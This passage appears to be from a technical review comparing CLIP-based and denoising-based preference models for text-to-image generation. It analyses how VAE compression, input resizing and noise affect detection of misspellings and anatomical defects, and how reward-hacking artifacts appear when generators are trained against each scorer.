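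Splitting an image into patches does not force CLIP to lose detail. The ViT-H/14 version turns the 588 color values of each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers, which is large enough to hold them all. If a detail is visible at 224 × 224 pixels but missing from the final features, the cause is the encoder's architecture or training.

A rough calculation shows which hands are large enough to test this. Suppose a hand has six spread fingers, with gaps as wide as the fingers. The six fingers and five gaps form 11 stripes, so in a hand W pixels across, each stripe is W/11 pixels wide. After shrinking, it is

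W / (11 × 4.57)

pixels wide. An image needs at least one pixel per stripe to show alternating stripes, so the hand must be at least 50 pixels across in the original. A 100-pixel hand leaves two pixels per stripe. HPSv2's input can therefore show the sixth finger, provided that the fingers are spread, and resizing would not explain a failure to penalize it.

Resizing can explain a failure on the letters. In *TokBench*, a test of how well VAEs and similar autoencoders rebuild text and faces, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that a letter needs at least 5 × 5 pixels to be legible. The shrunken letters are smaller than that, so they can't be used to test whether CLIP learned to represent spelling during training.

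### Small text and faces after compression

The text part of TokBench has 6,000 photographs and documents containing 76,126 words, all of which a text-recognition network reads correctly in the originals. Each VAE encodes and decodes the pictures, and the network then reads the words again. A word counts as preserved only if every letter is right, including its case. As a baseline, TokBench resizes the pictures to the test size and back without a VAE.

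The words are grouped by letter size relative to the picture, measured for ordinary horizontal words as the average width of a letter. Some groups cover the same range at two test sizes, so the same words can be compared at both. The table gives the percentage of words preserved, with letter widths scaled to a picture whose longer side is 1,024 pixels.

| VAE | Letters 10–20 pixels wide: tested at 1,024 | Same words at 512 | Letters 20–31 pixels wide: tested at 512 | Same words at 256 |
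|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 98.4 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 86.1 |
| SDXL | 75.8 | 16.5 | 62.9 | 6.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 95.8 | 56.6 | 91.6 | 36.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 96.8 | 70.3 | 94.6 | 50.7 |

The OPEN sign in the running example, with letters 20 pixels tall and perhaps 14 wide, belongs to the first group. At full size, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 preserves 95.8% of such words, close to the result for resizing alone. At 512 pixels, it preserves 56.6%, a drop of 39 points, whereas resizing alone lowers the result by 6. Most of the additional loss therefore occurs because the VAE has fewer cells for each letter.

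DRM may therefore receive an unreadable version of a word that DiNa-LRM receives intact, because DiNa-LRM keeps most pictures at their original size. The two models use the same VAE and start from the same generator, so pretraining could not explain this difference. The problem is worse for the SDXL version of LRM, because SDXL's VAE loses about a quarter of these words even at full size.

The last two columns help interpret DRM's small gain from larger training pictures. Going from 256 to 512 pixels raises the share of preserved words from 36.3% to 91.6%, but DRM's accuracy rose by at most 2.1 points. Either few human choices in DRM's test sets depended on text, or DRM made little use of the clearer letters.

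The VAEs of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have the same grid of cells, so the difference in their results suggests that Stable Diffusion 3.5's extra numbers per cell help, though the two VAEs also differ in their training. FLUX.1-dev's VAE stores 16 numbers per cell, as Stable Diffusion 3.5's does, but preserves more words in every column, so the size of the latent is not the only factor.

TokBench also has 17,700 faces. A face-recognition network compares each face before and after reconstruction, and a similarity of 1 means that the features it extracts did not change. The faces closest in size to the 100-pixel hand are those between 51 and 102 pixels across in a 1,024-pixel picture. For these, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 reaches a similarity of 0.94 at full size and 0.61 at 512 pixels. SDXL's VAE reaches 0.69 and 0.31, and resizing alone gives 1.00 and 0.95.

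The face results are only a rough guide to how well a VAE preserves hands. The face-recognition network responds to subtle proportions that distinguish one person from another, which a VAE could alter while leaving the face well formed. It could also blur a hand without changing the number of fingers. The face results show that detail at this scale is at risk at 512 pixels, but not how often a VAE would remove a sixth finger when reconstructing an image.

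TokBench uses real pictures, so its results may also underestimate how well small text survives in generated ones. The autoencoder of a latent diffusion model rebuilds generated pictures more accurately than real ones, and a detector called AEROBLADE relies on this difference, according to *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026).

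The results may be too optimistic for misspelled words. A recognition network can learn which words are common and output one of them when the letters are blurred. A blurred OPEN would then count as preserved, but the network might also read an equally blurred OEPN as OPEN. Researchers could check this by rendering each word with two letters swapped and repeating the test.

### Compression and the training loss

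An autoencoder might lose text because its code is too small or because its training loss gives letters too little weight. Wu, Luo and colleagues tested the effect of code size by training discrete autoencoders, which replace each cell of the encoded image with an entry from a fixed codebook. They used downsampling factors of 16 and 8, and the factor of 8 gives four times as many cells.

Trained on ImageNet, the two versions preserved 3.0% and 26.0% of words. Adding 230,000 text-heavy pictures to the training set raised these figures only to 3.9% and 27.5%. Grid size therefore mattered far more than the amount of text in the training pictures.

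Changing the loss may have a much larger effect than changing the pictures. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *InsightTok* that standard losses give too little weight to text and faces because these regions are small and the rest of the picture dominates the average. In the running example, the word on the sign covers about 56 × 20 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, so the average error hardly changes even if the autoencoder makes the word unreadable.

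InsightTok adds a separate loss for text. During training, a text detector finds the words in a picture, and the method crops the same regions from the original and the reconstruction. It resizes each crop to 32 × 128 pixels and passes it through a text-recognition network. The added loss is

L_text = Σₙ (aₙ / a) · (1/5) Σₗ ‖Fₗ(rₙ) − Fₗ(r̂ₙ)‖² / (HₗWₗ)

where rₙ and r̂ₙ are the original and reconstructed crops of region n, aₙ/a is the region's share of the picture, and Fₗ is the output of the recognition network at one of five layers, with height Hₗ and width Wₗ. If the reconstruction turns an E into a blur, the recognition features change a lot even though few pixels do. A similar loss compares faces.

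On TokBench at 512 pixels, InsightTok preserved 53.1% of words, compared with 24.2% for the best earlier autoencoder with the same codebook size and downsampling factor. Both store a picture as 1,024 codebook entries of 14 bits each, so the improvement did not come from a longer code. InsightTok's pixel error on ImageNet was also slightly lower, so the improvement in text did not make general reconstruction worse.

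The two autoencoders differed in more than their loss. Yue and colleagues trained InsightTok in three stages and used selected text- and face-rich pictures in the second. Such pictures had only a small effect in TokBench, so they probably do not explain the whole gain, but a clean test would require training the same autoencoder with and without the added losses.

InsightTok still lost most words with small letters. When letters were 5 to 10 pixels wide at the test size, it preserved 16.4% of words, compared with 2.3% for the earlier autoencoder. This may be partly because the loss weights each region by its area, so the smallest words get the least weight. Yue and colleagues chose this weighting because tiny words produce such large errors that they would otherwise dominate training.

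These results and another comparison in TokBench fit the theory that, when the code is small, reconstruction discards details that contribute little to the average error. In that comparison, at 256 pixels, the discrete autoencoder UniTok preserved 44.6% of words and SDXL's VAE preserved 34.2%, although SDXL's VAE had lower pixel error on the same pictures.

The VAE stays frozen when the denoising preference models are trained. Training on human choices can therefore teach the denoising network to use letters that are in the latent, but it cannot restore letters the VAE has removed. A VAE trained with a loss like InsightTok's might preserve more letters, but it would produce different latents, so the generator would also need retraining.

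### What added noise does to a misspelling

DiNa-LRM normally replaces 40% of its input with noise, which might hide a misspelling that the VAE preserved. Suppose that swapping the E and the P in OPEN changes n numbers in the latent by an amount δ each. With the usual mixture (1 − t)z + tε, an ideal classifier that knew exactly what the two versions looked like would confuse them with probability

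Φ( −(1 − t) δ √n / (2t) )

where Φ is the same function as in DiNa-LRM's loss. The chance of error falls as n grows because the classifier can combine evidence from many numbers.

At full size, the two letters cover about nine cells, or roughly 140 latent numbers. If δ is 0.2, the classifier is wrong 4% of the time at t = 0.4 and 31% of the time at t = 0.7. At 512 pixels, the letters cover only about 35 latent numbers, and the error at t = 0.4 rises to 19%. At DiT-Reward's noise level of 0.005, the noise has practically no effect at either size.

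The value of δ is an assumption, and a real network would do worse than the ideal classifier. But the calculation suggests that moderate noise doesn't necessarily hide a misspelling in a full-size picture. Noise does more damage in a smaller picture, where fewer latent numbers describe each letter.

### Reading a word and checking its spelling

A model that can read the words in a picture may not notice when they are misspelled. CLIP tends to treat written text as evidence of what a picture shows. For example, a search for "nine hearts" returned a picture with 11 hearts and the digit 9. Using text this way requires only enough information to tell one likely word or number from another. To check spelling, a model must also distinguish the intended word from a slightly misspelled version.

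CLIP's training may even encourage it to ignore the difference, since people who caption a sign that reads OEPN may write the intended word.

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that says OPEN, and a CLIP-based preference model scores three otherwise identical pictures:

| Word on the sign | Score | Predicted chance that the OPEN picture wins |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 25.0 | – |
| OEPN | 24.9 | 52% |
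| SHUT | 22.0 | 95% |

The model clearly recognizes the word, but the misspelling barely affects its score. A test that used only signs with different words would wrongly suggest that the model checks spelling. Treating text as subject matter could also raise the score of a picture that has a large OPEN sign but leaves out the children mentioned in the prompt.

Denoising networks could have a similar problem for a different reason. When a generator restores a noisy picture of a sign, it can use the word OPEN in the prompt to predict the letters. At high noise levels, its features might therefore represent the word in the prompt better than the word in the picture. At low noise levels, it can largely copy the letters from the picture without comparing them with the prompt.

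A test of the training objective should use letters that are legible in the inputs of both kinds of backbone. Letters 50 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture would be 11 pixels wide in HPSv2's input and 25 pixels wide in DRM's. In TokBench, at a test size of 256 pixels, resizing alone preserved 98.4% of words with letters at least 10 pixels wide. At a test size of 512, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 preserved 97.3% of words with letters at least 15 pixels wide. If a preference model still gave OPEN and OEPN the same score with letters this large, image size and VAE compression would be unlikely explanations. A probe on the frozen backbone could then show whether its features distinguish the two spellings.

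### Labels that identify defects

Preference data may contain many examples of bad anatomy, even though the labels do not identify them. Annotators flagged body problems in about 21% of the pictures in the ImageReward dataset. If such problems occurred independently in the two pictures of a pair, exactly one of them would have a problem in

2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 33%

of pairs, or about 45,000 of the 136,892 comparisons. The true share is probably lower, because the prompt affects both pictures. If it asks for a landscape, for example, neither picture is likely to contain a malformed hand.

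Even if the share were much lower, anatomy could still affect the choice in thousands of pairs. If ImageReward fails to penalize large anatomical errors, a lack of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. However, the flags cover all kinds of body problems, so they cannot be used to count the pairs that involve an extra finger. The flagged images also come from older generators, whose errors may be more obvious than those of current ones.

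Some datasets and models use more detailed feedback than a single overall choice. Liu and colleagues cite *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) as extending the early approach to fine-grained feedback. Zhang and colleagues list *VisionReward* (2024), which learns several dimensions of preference, among the models that judge visual quality with a vision-language backbone. Labels for separate problems make it easier to tell whether a picture lost because of a malformed hand or its lighting.

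Researchers could also use flags like those in ImageReward to test anatomy directly. They could select the pairs in which only one picture has a flagged hand and people preferred the other picture, then measure how often each preference model agrees. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of the pairs, about 230 independent pairs are enough for a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy to be statistically significant.

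The pairs would still need to be sorted by the size of the hand. If CLIP-based models failed only on hands less than 50 pixels across, resizing would be a likely cause. If they also failed on large, clearly visible hands while denoising models succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence of a weakness in CLIP's features.

### Evidence from detectors of generated pictures

Detectors of AI-generated pictures provide indirect evidence about low-level detail, because generators can leave faint traces in texture and pixel patterns. Konstantinidou and colleagues compared backbones for RINE, a detector that trains a small network on features from a backbone's intermediate layers. They kept the training pictures and the rest of the design the same, except for a few settings they tuned for each backbone.

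The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. Synthbuster is a controlled benchmark with pictures from nine generators. Chameleon's pictures come from online creative communities, and ITW-SM's come from four social media platforms.

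| Backbone | Synthbuster | Chameleon | ITW-SM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 L/14 | 99.1 | 87.3 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 99.4 | 86.6 | 96.5 | 94.1 |
| CLIP L/14 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 96.5 | 91.9 |
| CLIP H/14 | 97.0 | 81.2 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 74.8 | 85.9 | 90.0 | 83.6 |

DINOv2, which learns without captions, did best on average. Konstantinidou and colleagues suggest that matching pictures with captions may teach CLIP to rely on meaning and neglect texture and local flaws. This agrees with the theory of what captions leave out, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

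The other results make the explanation less convincing. BLIP-2, which also learns from captions, came within a point of DINOv2. The original CLIP L/14 and OpenCLIP L/14 have the same basic architecture and contrastive objective but different training pictures. Their scores are 8.4 points apart, nearly three times DINOv2's 3.0-point lead over CLIP L/14. The gap between the two CLIP models also depends on the test, since OpenCLIP L/14 did better than CLIP L/14 on Chameleon.

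The detector's training pictures mattered more than most changes of backbone. With DINOv2, RINE averaged 80.8% when trained only on pictures from one family of generators, and 94.8% when trained on AI-generated pictures shared on Twitter and an equal number of real ones. A preference model might likewise miss defects in pictures from new generators because its training pairs came from old ones, even if its backbone represents those defects well.

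The choice of crop also mattered. Developers of detectors often crop pictures instead of resizing them, because resizing can erase fine traces. When Konstantinidou and colleagues took crops from highly textured areas instead of the center, RINE's average with DINOv2 rose from 91.3% to 94.9%, a gain slightly larger than the difference between DINOv2 and CLIP L/14. They compared two kinds of crop, so the result does not show how much resizing itself affects detection.

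Cropping could also help separate the effects of resolution and training in preference models. In a 224 × 224 crop taken at full resolution, a 100-pixel hand spans about seven of CLIP's patches instead of one and a half. A CLIP-based model could score the whole picture along with crops of hands and signs. If it then detected defects it had missed before, its earlier failures would have come from the small input rather than from contrastive pretraining.

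The study has no MAE or denoising network among its backbones, so it cannot show whether reconstruction training helps. The closest case is SPAI, a detector that learns to restore missing frequencies in real pictures. It averaged 95.3%, close to RINE's 94.9%, but the two detectors differ in several other ways.

The pixel patterns that help a detector may also be invisible to people. They can appear in a picture with perfect hands and may be missing from one with six fingers. The results therefore suggest which encoders retain fine detail, but not which ones would support better judgments of anatomy.

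### Whether a latent can hide a defect

Liu and colleagues, who developed a denoising model, warn that scoring latents may underweight some defects in the pixels. Zhang and colleagues, who developed another, argue that the CLIP-style encoders in vision-language models compress images into features dominated by meaning, which makes those models less sensitive to structural flaws. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be right because a VAE and a CLIP encoder may lose different details.

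A preference model built on a denoising model can miss a defect because it scores latents. When it scores an existing picture, the VAE's encoder may drop the difference between a correct word and a misspelled one. When it scores a generator's latent directly, the decoder may turn an adequate latent into unreadable letters, which the preference model never receives.

TokBench suggests that this warning matters for tiny text, small pictures and older VAEs, but much less for large text in a full-size picture. At 1,024 pixels, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 preserved 98.5% of words with letters at least 20 pixels wide, compared with 99.3% for resizing alone. For letters 5 to 10 pixels wide, the figures fell to 74.9% for that VAE and 95.2% for resizing, while SDXL's VAE preserved only 31.4%.

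Liu and colleagues describe larger failures. After long training against DiNa-LRM, generators added unrequested people or objects, or drifted towards an anime style. A VAE latent can represent changes of this size, so these examples show that the score can reward the wrong things, but not that the latent lacked the information needed to penalize them.

DiNa-LRM was also found to generally favor attractive pictures with small departures from the prompt over less attractive ones that follow it strictly. It could fail to penalize a small departure such as a misspelled sign in an otherwise good picture, even when the letters are intact in its input, because its score gives more weight to appearance.

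Zhang and colleagues support their claim about structural flaws by showing that a generator trained against DRM produces fewer visible errors than generators trained against PickScore or HPSv3. But the training method also differs, so the comparison does not isolate what each backbone can detect. They do not test the claim on image pairs that differ only in structure.

DRM's input size is another problem for Zhang and colleagues' argument. At 512 pixels, its VAE makes many small words unreadable before the denoising network processes them. HPSv3's backbone accepts pictures at varying resolutions, so if it receives the picture at full size, it could retain more legible small text than DRM does, even though its vision encoder has the kind of pretraining they criticize.

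## What happens when a generator is trained against each scorer

Training a generator to raise a preference model's score also tests what the score responds to. The generator produces thousands of pictures, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. If the score hardly differs between a sign that reads OPEN and one that reads OEPN, training does little to correct the spelling. It can even make spelling worse if misspelled signs tend to appear in pictures that score well for other reasons. The generator may also drift towards pictures that the preference model overrates, such as landscapes with an unrequested face. Raising the score in ways that people do not value is called reward hacking.

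A fixed set of test pairs can miss such weaknesses because it contains only the mistakes that its generators made. But the outcome of training also depends on the training method, the prompts, the scoring head and the generator's abilities. A difference between two trained generators is good evidence about the backbones only if these other factors match. The comparison of DiT-Reward with HPSv3 comes closest to matching them.

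### Reward gradients and group comparisons

Reward feedback learning (ReFL) trains the generator using the gradient of the preference model's score. The generator runs most of its denoising steps as usual, then estimates the finished latent from a late step, and the preference model scores that estimate. Liu and colleagues used 40 denoising steps and began tracking gradients at one of the last ten.

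Flow-GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, needs only the scores. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, with random noise added along the way so that they differ. Each picture's advantage is its score relative to the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the denoising steps that produced images with a positive advantage more likely, and those that produced the other images less likely. A penalty weighted by β discourages large departures from the generator's original behavior.

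Suppose four pictures of the OPEN sign score 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the second and fourth signs are misspelled and spelling doesn't affect the score, the misspelled pictures have an average advantage of 0.45, so this update favors them. Over many groups these chance effects cancel out, unless misspelling tends to occur with something that raises the score. Scores of 5.000, 5.002, 5.004 and 5.006 would give the same advantages, so tiny, meaningless differences can influence training as much as large ones.

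The training method may affect which attributes can improve. In LRM's experiments, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the noisiest denoising steps raised its overall score on GenEval, the test of object counts, colors and positions, from 42.6 to 48.3. Training on only the cleanest steps lowered it to 40.1. A picture's layout is largely settled in the early, noisy steps, so ReFL, which trains on late steps, is probably less able than Flow-GRPO to correct a wrong count, whichever scorer it uses.

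### DiT-Reward against HPSv3

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice with Flow-GRPO, once against DiT-Reward and once against HPSv3, using the same prompts, sampling and optimization settings. The generator made 512 × 512 pixel images in groups of 16, and each update used 384 images. DiT-Reward scored the latents directly, while HPSv3 scored the decoded images.

Every 60 steps, up to step 1,080, each generator made pictures from 2,048 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated every picture from 1 to 10 on four dimensions and gave a separate overall rating. Averaged over the 18 checkpoints, GPT-5's overall rating was 7.41 for the generator trained against DiT-Reward and 7.18 for the one trained against HPSv3. Gemini-3-Flash's averages were 7.02 and 6.61. The table shows DiT-Reward's lead on each rating.

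| Rating | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Visual quality | +0.39 | +0.69 |
| Realism | +0.38 | +0.62 |
| Detail richness | +0.49 | +0.68 |
| Prompt alignment | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The untrained generator had an overall rating of 7.29 from GPT-5 and 6.53 from Gemini-3-Flash. By GPT-5's ratings, training against HPSv3 made the pictures slightly worse on average, which accounts for about half of DiT-Reward's lead. Training against DiT-Reward raised the average rating by only 0.12 points. These averages cover the whole run, including early checkpoints that had changed little and the last two, where both generators were visibly reward hacking. They do not measure each generator at its best.

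DiT-Reward had the higher overall rating at all 18 checkpoints under both judges. However, Yang and colleagues ran each training once, and every checkpoint builds on the one before, so the 18 results are not independent. Random variation in the individual ratings is a smaller problem. If the ratings of single pictures had a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two averages over 2,048 pictures would have a standard error of about 0.05. It is not known how much a second pair of runs would differ from the first.

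The ratings also combine attributes that this section needs to separate. The prompt alignment item covers subject, count, attributes and scene in one number, so DiT-Reward could have led on colors and trailed on counts, or the reverse. There is no separate item for spelling or anatomy. A judge could mark down a malformed hand under visual quality, which includes freedom from artifacts, or under realism. DiT-Reward's lead on those two items could therefore reflect better anatomy, but it could also reflect better lighting or texture. Both judges are vision-language models and may overlook some defects. HPSv3 is also built on a vision-language model, so any weaknesses it shares with the judges are more likely to have helped it than hurt it.

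DiT-Reward and the generator trained against it both started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Yang and colleagues present this as a strength, since developers of language models often derive the reward model and the trained model from the same network. But the shared starting model leaves open whether the gains come from a denoising backbone in general or from this match. The match could also explain the lower prompt alignment, if DiT-Reward fails to detect errors in pictures from its own generator, as Stable Diffusion 3 seemed to do in the classifier tests by Jeong and colleagues. Training FLUX.1-dev against the same two scorers, with DiT-Reward re-encoding the decoded pictures, would help separate these explanations.

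### Failures after long training

DiT-Reward's own score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 during the run and was still rising after the judges' ratings had peaked. By about step 1,020, reward hacking was visible in both runs. Faces and objects became frontal and stiff, more invented details appeared, and the pictures converged on a few styles and followed the prompt less closely.

The two generators also failed in different ways. Training against HPSv3 tended to increase saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colors and shapes. Training against DiT-Reward preserved overall structure better but could produce muted colors, unrequested faces and a poorer match with the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the denoising backbone has a stronger prior over image structure, while the vision-language model is better at following instructions.

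Part of the difference could come from the heads, because DiT-Reward's score doesn't use the features computed for the words of the prompt. But this can't explain all of it, because DiNa-LRM's head does use those features, and Liu and colleagues also found unrequested people in pictures from a generator trained against DiNa-LRM for a long time.

Yang and colleagues mention spurious faces only for DiT-Reward, although HPSv3, DiT-Reward and DiNa-LRM all learned from HPDv3. If the faces came from a preference for faces among HPDv3's annotators, all three scorers would probably encourage them, so the cause may instead be the denoising backbones or scoring in latent space. This evidence is weak because it rests on the researchers' descriptions of example pictures. Running a face detector on pictures from prompts that mention no people could measure how often each trained generator adds a face.

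Training length also affects these comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that in long runs, scores from PickScore, which they had not used in training, stopped rising or fell. Adding the generator's original training loss to ReFL, or penalizing departures from the original generator in Flow-GRPO, delayed the problem. A scorer could therefore appear more robust only because its developers stopped training earlier or used a stronger penalty.

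### DiNa-LRM and DRM under automatic evaluation

Liu and colleagues also used ReFL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against DiNa-LRM or HPSv3, for 150 steps with otherwise identical settings. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose faster with DiNa-LRM. But PickScore is a CLIP model, so it would not rise with improvements in anything CLIP does not represent. They also trained SDXL against DiNa-LRM or LRM, which are both built on SDXL. DiNa-LRM again raised PickScore more, so two scorers with the same backbone can have quite different effects on a generator.

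Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO against PickScore, HPSv3 and DRM. They also trained it against DRM with Step-GRPO, their own variant. Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage, based on the finished picture. Step-GRPO generates several candidates for the next latent at each step, and DRM scores them immediately. The table shows the average scores that three evaluators gave the resulting pictures. ImageReward is built on BLIP, PickScore on CLIP and HPSv3 on a vision-language model.

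| Trained against | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM, with Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

With plain Flow-GRPO, the three trained generators are nearly tied on ImageReward and PickScore. On HPSv3, the generator trained against DRM scores higher than the one trained against HPSv3. DRM cannot predict HPSv3's score better than HPSv3 does, so the HPSv3 run had probably not converged. If so, the comparison mainly measures how quickly each score improves a generator under these settings, as the ReFL comparison does. Faster training is useful to developers, but it does not show which image attributes affect the score.

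Another set of results shows why general preference scores are poor evaluators for that purpose. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Flow-GRPO, lists several trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table compares the untrained generator with a Flow-GRPO version that was presumably trained on PickScore, since its PickScore is much higher than the others'. The text-rendering score uses optical character recognition to check the words in a picture.

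| Measure | Untrained | Flow-GRPO version with the highest PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.316 |
| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.68 |

All the preference scores rose, but GenEval fell by nine points. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their three Flow-GRPO generators with broadly the same kind of scores, so a similar drop could have gone unnoticed.

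GenEval fell, but a generator can reach a high PickScore and still get counts and positions right. The generator trained with the method that *DiffusionNFT* introduces reached a higher PickScore, 23.80, along with 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering. PickScore therefore seems to penalize wrong counts and positions too weakly to prevent them. One of the other Flow-GRPO versions scores 0.95 on GenEval and another scores 0.92 on text rendering, so the generator can learn both skills.

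The gain in text rendering is harder to interpret. Many letters are illegible at PickScore's small input size, but large ones remain readable, and training may have improved those. Sharper pictures would also be easier for the recognition software to read, even if PickScore never distinguished correct spellings from wrong ones.

### Object counts after training

DRM had the opposite effect on GenEval. Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.78 after training with Step-GRPO. Counting improved from 0.50 to 0.80, color binding from 0.52 to 0.70, and position from 0.24 to 0.37. DRM was trained only on human preferences, not directly on counting.

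Together with the PickScore result, this is the most favorable evidence for a denoising backbone on counting. The two runs started from the same generator, and their GenEval scores moved in opposite directions. But they used different training methods, and the PickScore run may have been much longer. Zhang and colleagues report no GenEval results for DRM with plain Flow-GRPO, or for their own PickScore and HPSv3 runs. GenEval also counts objects with an automatic detector, so a generator can score higher by producing clearer, better separated objects without getting better at producing the requested number.

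The improvement seems to conflict with Jeong and colleagues' finding that image generators used as classifiers count objects worse than CLIP. One possible explanation is that Stable Diffusion 3 did count objects well in pictures it had generated, and DRM, which starts from a closely related generator, was also scoring pictures from its own kind of generator during this training. If so, the gain might be smaller for an unrelated generator.

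*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, which introduced LRM, provides a second comparison. Its training method, latent preference optimization (LPO), generates four candidates for the next latent at each denoising step. LRM scores them, and if the best and worst scores differ by enough, training makes the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. An earlier method, SPO, works similarly but uses a scorer derived from PickScore. Diffusion-DPO has no scorer and trains the generator directly on pairs that people judged. The table gives the paper's GenEval results in percent.

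| Training | Counting, SD 1.5 | Counting, SDXL | Position, SDXL | Color binding, SDXL | Overall, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 30.9 | 9.3 | 19.0 | 49.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 36.3 | 45.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 57.8 |
| SPO | 32.5 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 50.5 |
| LPO | 40.9 | 43.8 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 59.3 |

LPO improved SDXL's counting by 13 points, while SPO improved it by only one. Diffusion-DPO did slightly better than LPO, by just four of GenEval's 320 counting pictures. Diffusion-DPO's result suggests that the human choices in Pick-a-Pic already favor correct counts enough to teach SDXL to count better. SPO's scorer learned from choices in the same collection, but training SDXL with SPO produced hardly any of that improvement.

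The loss could have occurred in SPO's CLIP backbone, but two other differences between SPO and LPO probably matter more. The first is that SPO trains only up to timestep 750 out of 1,000, because its scorer is unreliable on the blurred pictures at higher noise. The steps it skips come early in generation and largely determine the layout. In the LRM experiments, restricting LPO to timesteps up to 700 lowered its overall GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 48.4 to 44.9.

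The other difference is that LRM's training pairs were filtered, partly by CLIP score and VQAScore. Without the filter, the GenEval score after LPO was 45.7. LPO's lead over SPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.9 points. If the two effects simply add up, the range of noise levels accounts for 3.5 points and the filter for 2.7, which leaves less than two points for everything else, including the backbone.

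The noise range depends partly on the backbone, because a denoising network can process very noisy latents and CLIP was never trained to do so. This ability helps the network score unfinished pictures, but it does not show that the network represents the count in a finished picture better than CLIP does. The filter is separate from LRM's backbone. Its two alignment scores both depend on CLIP's image encoder, so contrastive features may account for some of LPO's improvement in counting by affecting which training pairs were chosen.

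### Detailed pictures under CLIP and BLIP scorers

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed pictures scores that are too low. They divide the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the prompt t, written I(v; t), and the remainder, I(v | t). They then approximate CLIP's score as

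I(v; t) / √( I(t) · (I(v; t) + I(v | t)) )

Suppose the prompt contains 4 bits of information. A plain picture that shares 3 bits with it and has 1 bit of other detail scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer picture that shares 3.5 bits and has 6 bits of other detail scores 3.5/√(4 × 9.5) = 0.57, although it matches the prompt better.

This formula follows the form of cosine similarity, and real CLIP scores may not match it. The contrastive loss leads to a similar prediction. At its optimum, the similarity between a picture and a caption depends on how likely the caption is for that picture. If 10% of captions for a plain picture of a cat are "a cat", but only 2% are for a picture of a cat in an ornate library, the ideal similarity to "a cat" is lower for the library picture by log 5, or about 1.6. The penalty would then depend on how people describe detailed pictures, so longer prompts should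 reduce it.

Ba and colleagues tested existing scorers on pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, adding a third picture for each prompt. To make it, they expanded the prompt with a language model and gave the longer version to a more recent generator. The table shows how often each scorer ranked this third picture above the one people had preferred in the original pair; random guessing would give 50%.

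| Scorer | Ranked the detailed picture higher |
|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 52.8% |
| BLIP's matching task, no preference training | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 75.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 77.8% |

None of these scorers ranked the detailed picture lower in most cases, and PickScore ranked it higher in three out of four. So the claim that preference models penalize detail is too strong in general, though ImageReward's result is close to chance. Ba and colleagues ranked the third picture best because of how they had made it, and people might have preferred the simpler picture in some cases, especially if the expanded prompt added things that were not in the original.

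The aesthetic predictor, which uses frozen CLIP features and no prompt, did best. Ba and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP into a scorer that uses only the picture, and it ranked the detailed picture higher every time. A contrastive backbone can evidently support a score that rewards detail. However, the scorer may have reached perfect accuracy by learning to recognize pictures from the newer generator.

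Ba and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by backpropagating scores, much as ReFL does. When they used CLIP without preference training, the generator collapsed. Its aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280. With their picture-only scorer, the two measures rose to 6.45 and 335. Both scorers have a CLIP backbone, so the difference must come from how they were trained and whether they use the prompt.

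The results for the established preference models are descriptions of example pictures. Training against HPSv2 changed the tone but added little detail, and training against ImageReward changed almost nothing. PickScore did add detail, contrary to the prediction that such scorers lead to sparse pictures, but it distorted styles and colors. HPSv3 also distorted colors in the runs by Yang and colleagues, whereas DiT-Reward tended to mute them. The two kinds of backbone may therefore lead to different color errors, but nobody has measured this with the same generator and training pairs.

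### Human judgments of trained generators

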